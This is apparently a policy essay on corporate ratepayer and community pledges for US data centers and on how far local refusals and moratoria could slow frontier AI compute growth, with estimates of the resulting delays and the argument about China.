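On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. The other commitments cover local hiring and help for the grid during shortages.

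The pledge isn't law. President Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), makes it "national policy" but sets no penalty and doesn't tell any agency to check compliance. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as an industry commitment in place of a new legal mandate. State commissions can make the promises binding through large-load tariffs and contracts, one utility at a time.

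In July Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. It is set to include 200 more utilities and data center developers, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*. According to EPA (2026), it now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Utilities could make a real difference because they propose the rates that commissions approve.

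The pledge does change what the companies say they will accept. In Ohio, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had backed the settlement that consumer advocates opposed, but AEP Ohio's stricter terms won. Less than a year later, all three promised to pay for power they don't use. By then they had also learned that commissions would impose such terms anyway.

There is less evidence that household bills have benefited. In October several Senate Democrats reported that data center companies still don't cover the whole cost of the grid expansion they need, according to ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, says customers in seven PJM states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024. The pledge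 applies to new upgrades, so those customers will probably keep paying for the earlier ones.

### Promises by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own promises about electricity, although other companies own most of the data centers they use.

In January 2026 OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) promised a plan for each Stargate campus and said the company would pay its own way on energy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of this plan and Microsoft's weren't yet clear. OpenAI gave the example of at least $175 million that its partners would spend on infrastructure and water projects in Wisconsin. This appears to be largely the same $175 million that Vantage is spending in Port Washington, which the city will repay from the campus's property taxes. If so, most of the money is a loan to the city,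 which is useful but much less generous than a gift.

On November 5, two days after the elections, OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a National Community Compact. The company will pay for electricity and grid infrastructure at campuses it owns and operates. It will also post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so other customers don't pay if a project fails.

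On election day, 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, chose to require guarantees like those in OpenAI's compact from large developers seeking tax breaks. The compact's timing suggests a response to the vote, but *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had worked on the compact for months and was already doing much of it. The larger problem is that the compact doesn't seem to cover the Abilene, New Mexico or Fairwater campuses, because OpenAI doesn't own them. OpenAI's January promise, by contrast, covered every Stargate site.

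Anthropic didn't sign the White House pledge in March, but in February it had already promised, in *Covering electricity price increases*, to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. New demand also raises the price of power for everyone in a region. Where new generation isn't ready, Anthropic says it will estimate that increase with outside experts and cover it, a commitment the other companies mostly don't spell out.

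Keeping that promise could be expensive, since PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of one auction's cost to data centers. The promise is weaker where Anthropic leases capacity in existing data centers, because there the company is only "exploring" ways to deal with its effect on prices. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, is probably one of these data centers.

### Who checks?

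Courts rarely treat a company's public promise as a contract with the people it affects, but somebody can sue over a utility contract or a court settlement.

| Commitment | Binding? | Who checks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's community plan | No | State commissions for rates, Microsoft for most of the rest | Declined tax breaks in Indiana |
| White House pledge | No | No single body | Senate Democrats dispute that companies pay in full |
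| Anthropic's price promise | No | Anthropic, with utilities and outside experts | No known public accounting |
| OpenAI's compact | Only after it posts a guarantee | Whoever holds the guarantee | Too recent |
| Amazon's commitment | No | Amazon's annual figures | Too recent |
| DTE's contracts for the Saline site | Yes | DTE and the state commission | Site wasn't open by September |

OpenAI has also promised to report annually on local hiring, community investment, water and energy at its project at a former uranium plant in Ohio. It says it will turn its principles into specific public measures through an Ohio Community Compact, which it still has to write with residents and officials. The compact could become binding if OpenAI signs it as a contract with a local government or group.

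### Fewer secrets and more money

The clearest change in conduct is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google say they have stopped asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Meta says it is reviewing its own agreements. Residents can check these claims by asking their officials or requesting the records. But if a company doesn't hold its developers to the same promise, a town may still not know who the customer is, as happened with Project Blue.

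Amazon will publish its energy and water use every year, according to *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026). Google made a similar concession on water earlier, after a lawsuit in The Dalles.

Amazon promised data center communities more than $1 billion over five years for things like free community college, job training and home energy upgrades. But D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash*, also reports that Amazon spent more than $1 billion in such communities over the past three years. Unless the new program comes on top of that spending, Amazon's average yearly spending there could fall.

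Meta has promised $1 billion too, and Google says its local programs will reach that total by the end of 2027. Google will also pay full real property taxes on the land and buildings of new campuses. Those taxes normally don't cover servers, which make up most of a data center's value.

Sam Burleigh, who helped start a citizens' group in Montour County, Pennsylvania, calls the companies' commitments "propaganda" (Huamani 2026, *'It's impossible to build without them'*). Supporters can answer that a training program helps the people who use it, whatever the company's motive. Both can be right, but neither point helps a resident who wants less noise.

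### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits and local groups agree to support the project, or at least not to oppose it. In the best-known example, the developers of an entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles signed one with a coalition of neighborhood groups and unions in 2001.

The developers agreed to spend at least $1 million on parks and recreation, $25,000 a year for five years on a residents' parking program, and $100,000 to start a job-referral program. They also offered up to $650,000 in interest-free loans for affordable housing. A fifth of the district's new homes had to be affordable, and the developers set a goal that 70% of the jobs would pay a living wage. In return, the coalition dropped its opposition, which let the developers avoid a long fight over city approvals.

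A group can usually demand the most just before an important vote, when the developer has a schedule to protect. But the resulting contract binds only the people who sign it. Other residents can still object or sue, so the company gets less certainty than it might hope for. A small group that signs early may also accept terms its neighbors would have refused. A good agreement specifies the sums, the deadlines, and who can enforce them. It also binds any later owner, which matters for data centers because developers often sell them.

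Saline Township's settlement serves some of the same purposes, but its promises were made to the township, not to residents. Its one-time payments were several times the cash in the Los Angeles agreement, but the project also costs many times more.

### Political money and lawsuits

While companies make concessions to towns, some industry leaders are spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began with $140 million. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that the total included $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Some AI company employees have formed a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which raises small donations and wants more oversight.

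Leading the Future aims to elect candidates who favor AI in general, so its budget doesn't measure spending on local siting fights. Advertising is a closer measure. The New York Times reported that Meta spent $6.4 million in late 2025 on television ads praising its data centers' effect on small towns. By the Carnegie figures, the whole $140 million equals the cost of ten days of delay at a 1 GW site, so companies have good reason to spend on politics even if it only sometimes works. Political spending didn't prevent the defeats on local ballots in November 2025.

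Lawsuits can work faster. The developer's suit against Saline Township was settled in about five weeks, and Hill County, Texas, dropped its moratorium after a developer demanded $100 million. In both cases, and in Gibraltar, Michigan, the plaintiffs were developers or landowners. The companies that would use the computers stayed out of court, so they can present themselves as good neighbors while others sue the town.

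### Changes in how much companies build

Companies have changed who pays, how they cool their buildings and what they disclose, but they haven't cut their overall plans. In July, Amazon raised its expected 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion. That increase is about 20 times the budget of its five-year community program. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend more than $600 billion this year, mostly on data centers in the United States, ABC News reports.

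In January 2025, OpenAI set out to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and it had passed that goal by April 2026, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It published its first community plan during those 15 months.

Garman (2026), who runs Amazon's cloud business, argued in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* that the country needs this construction to stay ahead in AI. Amazon's commitments are meant to help it keep building, so they are unlikely to reduce total construction.

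Individual projects still fail. In Hubbard, Ohio, 76% of voters approved a data center ban in November, and the mayor has since said a proposed 300 MW project there is dead.

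## How much could local refusals slow frontier AI?

Hubbard's voters ended a 300 MW project, less than 1% of the 33.8 GW due to open in 2027 in the 20 leading states. Refusals would have to remove far more capacity to slow frontier AI as a whole. Total capacity is also growing so fast that companies could make up even a large one-time loss within months.

### How fast compute is growing

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies are growing faster, with spending on compute rising about 4× a year at Anthropic and about 3× at OpenAI. A dollar buys roughly 30% more computing power each year, so OpenAI's compute is probably growing close to 4× a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on OpenAI's spending up to mid-2025, was 2.2×.

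Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold computing power equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100 processors, a standard unit among researchers. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so a county that refuses a new project today mostly affects capacity in later years.

Local opposition has had no clear effect so far on the growth of AI computing power. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, even as project cancellations multiplied. Epoch AI sees hints of a slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. Sales could also keep growing while installation slows, because a chip counts as sold even if it is stored in a warehouse until a building with power is available.

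### From lost capacity to lost time

Suppose compute grows by a factor *g* each year and refusals remove a fraction *f* of it. Companies then have (1 – *f*) times what they would have had, and they are behind by however long growth takes to close the gap. If that takes *d* years, then:

(1 – *f*) × *g*^*d* = 1, so *d* = ln(1/(1 – *f*)) / ln(*g*)

If *g* is 2.2 and companies lose 20% of their compute, it has to grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 to catch up. That sets them back ln(1.25)/ln(2.2) = 0.28 years, or 3.4 months.

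| Growth per year | 10% lost | 20% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× (OpenAI's spending to mid-2025) | 1.6 months | 3.4 months | 10.5 months |
| 2.6× (world capacity, 2026) | 1.3 months | 2.8 months | 8.7 months |
| 4× (OpenAI's compute, 2026) | 0.9 months | 1.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 9.1× (world capacity and better software) | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 3.8 months |

The last row counts better software as if it were extra chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that software progress makes the same training compute go about 3.5× further each year. Multiplying 2.6 by 3.5 gives 9.1.

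That row is right only if researchers can keep improving software at the same pace with fewer chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume they can't, because labs need compute to run experiments. For a one-time loss of compute, their model gives the same setback as the compute-only rows, because the lab loses chips and software progress in the same proportion in which it normally gains them.

Nobody has settled which assumption is closer to the truth. Whitfill and colleagues tested a different part of their theory on two families of open models and called the evidence limited. AI agents now do more of the research, and OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. These agents also run on chips, so software research may come to need more compute.

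### How large is the loss?

The formula uses a share of all compute, but a year's refusals remove only a share of that year's construction. When compute grows 2.6× a year, capacity added in the past year makes up about 60% of the total. Fortune (2026) estimated in May that blocked projects came to between 8% and 20% of one year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies. If the companies lost all those projects for good, their total compute would be 5% to 12% lower, a setback of three to seven weeks.

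Even seven weeks is probably too high. The 20% seems to come from dividing Data Center Watch's $156 billion for 2025, which includes projects that were only delayed, by the $785 billion the companies were expected to spend in 2026.

When a project moves, the company loses only the time it takes to move. If a fifth of each year's new capacity opened a year late, companies would always have about 12% less compute than they otherwise would, which is again about seven weeks of growth.

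Slow grid connections and equipment shortages delay projects too, but compute grew 2.6× in a year with all those delays included.

Refusals would delay frontier AI much more if they lowered the growth rate, because the gap would then widen every year. If growth fell from 2.6× to 2.2× a year, companies would need about 3.6 years to reach the level they would otherwise have reached in three. Whitfill and colleagues modeled a larger slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending plans. In their forecast, AI that can complete a month-long software task with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. To have a similar effect, refusals would have to stop a larger share of construction each year.

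The formula also assumes that a refused building means lost compute. If chips are scarcer than sites, the company installs them somewhere else and loses only time. Moody's, the credit rating agency, considered chip shortages the tighter limit in May, according to Fortune. Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to be short of 38 GW of power between 2026 and 2028, before counting any new sources developers find, according to *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Refusals can lower total compute only where sites with power are harder to get than chips, which may be true in 2028 even if it wasn't in May.

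### How companies can make up the loss

A lab can give training priority over its customers. Suppose it uses 40% of its compute for research and training and 60% to serve users, and then loses a fifth of the total. It can keep all its research and training going by cutting users' share of the compute by a third. That would reduce the revenue it needs to pay for the next data center, so it could probably do this for a while but not forever.

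A lab can also rent computing capacity. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI used only 10% to 15%. The capacity those five didn't use ran other companies' models, recommendation systems and much else. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. But Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* cites a vacancy rate of only 1% in 2025, so a lab that wants more capacity has to outbid other customers. The price of an hour on a processor had risen about 30% this year by May.

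Training can run across several buildings, and increasingly across several campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's multi-campus clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. A company that can train this way doesn't need one town to accept the whole project.

Other countries want the data centers too. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will rise from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. On the schedule Epoch AI published in June, OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates would reach the equivalent of 2 million H100s by the start of 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 was due to have this summer.

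*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies could put new data centers wherever conditions were best and send the work there by fiber. In that scenario, more than 95% of the capacity otherwise stuck waiting for a grid connection could open in 2030, mostly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula. The model accounts for power, water, fiber, land and financing risk, but companies would also have to deal with US export rules on chips and with local opposition, since Canadians and Norwegians may object for the same reasons as people in Ohio.

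### Where a refusal hurts more

A single site can matter a lot to one company. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the equivalent of around 500,000 H100s, which may have been close to half of Anthropic's computing capacity. If Anthropic had lost the site and found no replacement, the setback would have been up to six months by the formula, assuming 4× growth. The world's total capacity would have fallen by only about 3%.

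Few places can host the largest training runs. Epoch AI's June schedule showed only four sites reaching about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so fewer places can supply enough power for each new record-setting site. Morgan Stanley thinks opposition grows faster than a project's size, Lichtenberg reports. That would make the frontier companies' own campuses the hardest to approve and ordinary data centers of 5 to 10 MW easier.

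Replacing a refused site takes time. Qu and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes one to two years to build but new transmission lines take four to eight, and in some regions a new grid connection already takes five to seven. A company that loses a site with a grid connection may have to join the back of the queue for another. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning and use, so refusals would add to delays that were already getting longer.

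### Who gains from scarcity

If refusals did make compute scarce, companies that already have it would gain, including Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Owners of running data centers could charge more, and a new company with no sites would have to pay those prices or wait.

Local refusals might hurt the frontier labs less than everyone else, because Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid universities, startups and small AI companies for whatever computing capacity is available. The refusals could then barely delay the most advanced models while making it harder for anyone else to compete with the labs. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a version of this argument from the left, opposing moratoria because they would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that their supporters want to stop.

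Supporters of moratoria could answer that compute is already concentrated without them, that scarcity would also raise the leaders' costs, and that investors may lend less if they see delays. Lending could fall, but that would hurt heavily indebted developers before Google.

### The case for slowing AI this way

People who hope refusals will slow AI and people who fear they will both assume that the lost share will be large. Some in the industry think it could be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in August that Republicans and AI executives were in "full panic mode" about public opposition.

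In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office described the national bill as a pause to AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." On this view, Congress is far behind the technology, and construction is one of the few things the public can slow in the meantime. Even a few weeks of delay might help if researchers used them well. In one scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that each extra month of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%.

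The best reply is that a local refusal can't single out the training of stronger models. Customers, safety research and training all use the same chips, and a company short of compute could cut safety research first. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that many local campaigns focus on water, which some AI safety advocates consider a greatly exaggerated problem, and that activists may lose interest in the larger fight once they stop a nearby project.

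AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* acknowledges that developers move to neighboring districts and therefore calls for a national pause. That would prevent moves like the one from Memphis to Mississippi, but not a move to the Persian Gulf.

### Moratoria and oversight

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that pauses may calm a community for a while but won't slow projects already under way or reduce demand for compute. It recommends that companies disclose more, that states protect electricity customers with binding rules, and that communities use any pause to gather data and negotiate benefits.

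The first part of this argument fits the construction figures, but communities may not get the oversight without the pause. Companies made many of their promises on electricity and secrecy after opposition had begun to stop projects, and New York's order ties its pause to a study of what the rules should be. Brookings accepts that a moratorium can give officials time, so the disagreement is mostly about whether they will set up oversight before it ends.

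### The argument about China

American developers increasingly face local resistance to data centers, while China's government can build them with little. Richards (2026) warns in *America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas* that the United States could lose for lack of compute. The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares data centers to nuclear power, noting that China has 61 reactors and is building 39 more, while American construction stalled for decades. So far the comparison doesn't hold, because AI capacity is more than doubling every year.

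The United States also has a large lead in compute. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because the rival makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it closes in. Six months is a reasonable starting point because the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trails the leading closed models by six to seven months in hacking skills. A setback of a few weeks is far smaller than a complete stop.

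Gan's model also supports the worry about China. In the model, a rival with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and restraint by one country alone can raise the risk of catastrophe worldwide. So the argument about China would become much stronger if refusals began to lower America's growth rate while China's compute caught up.
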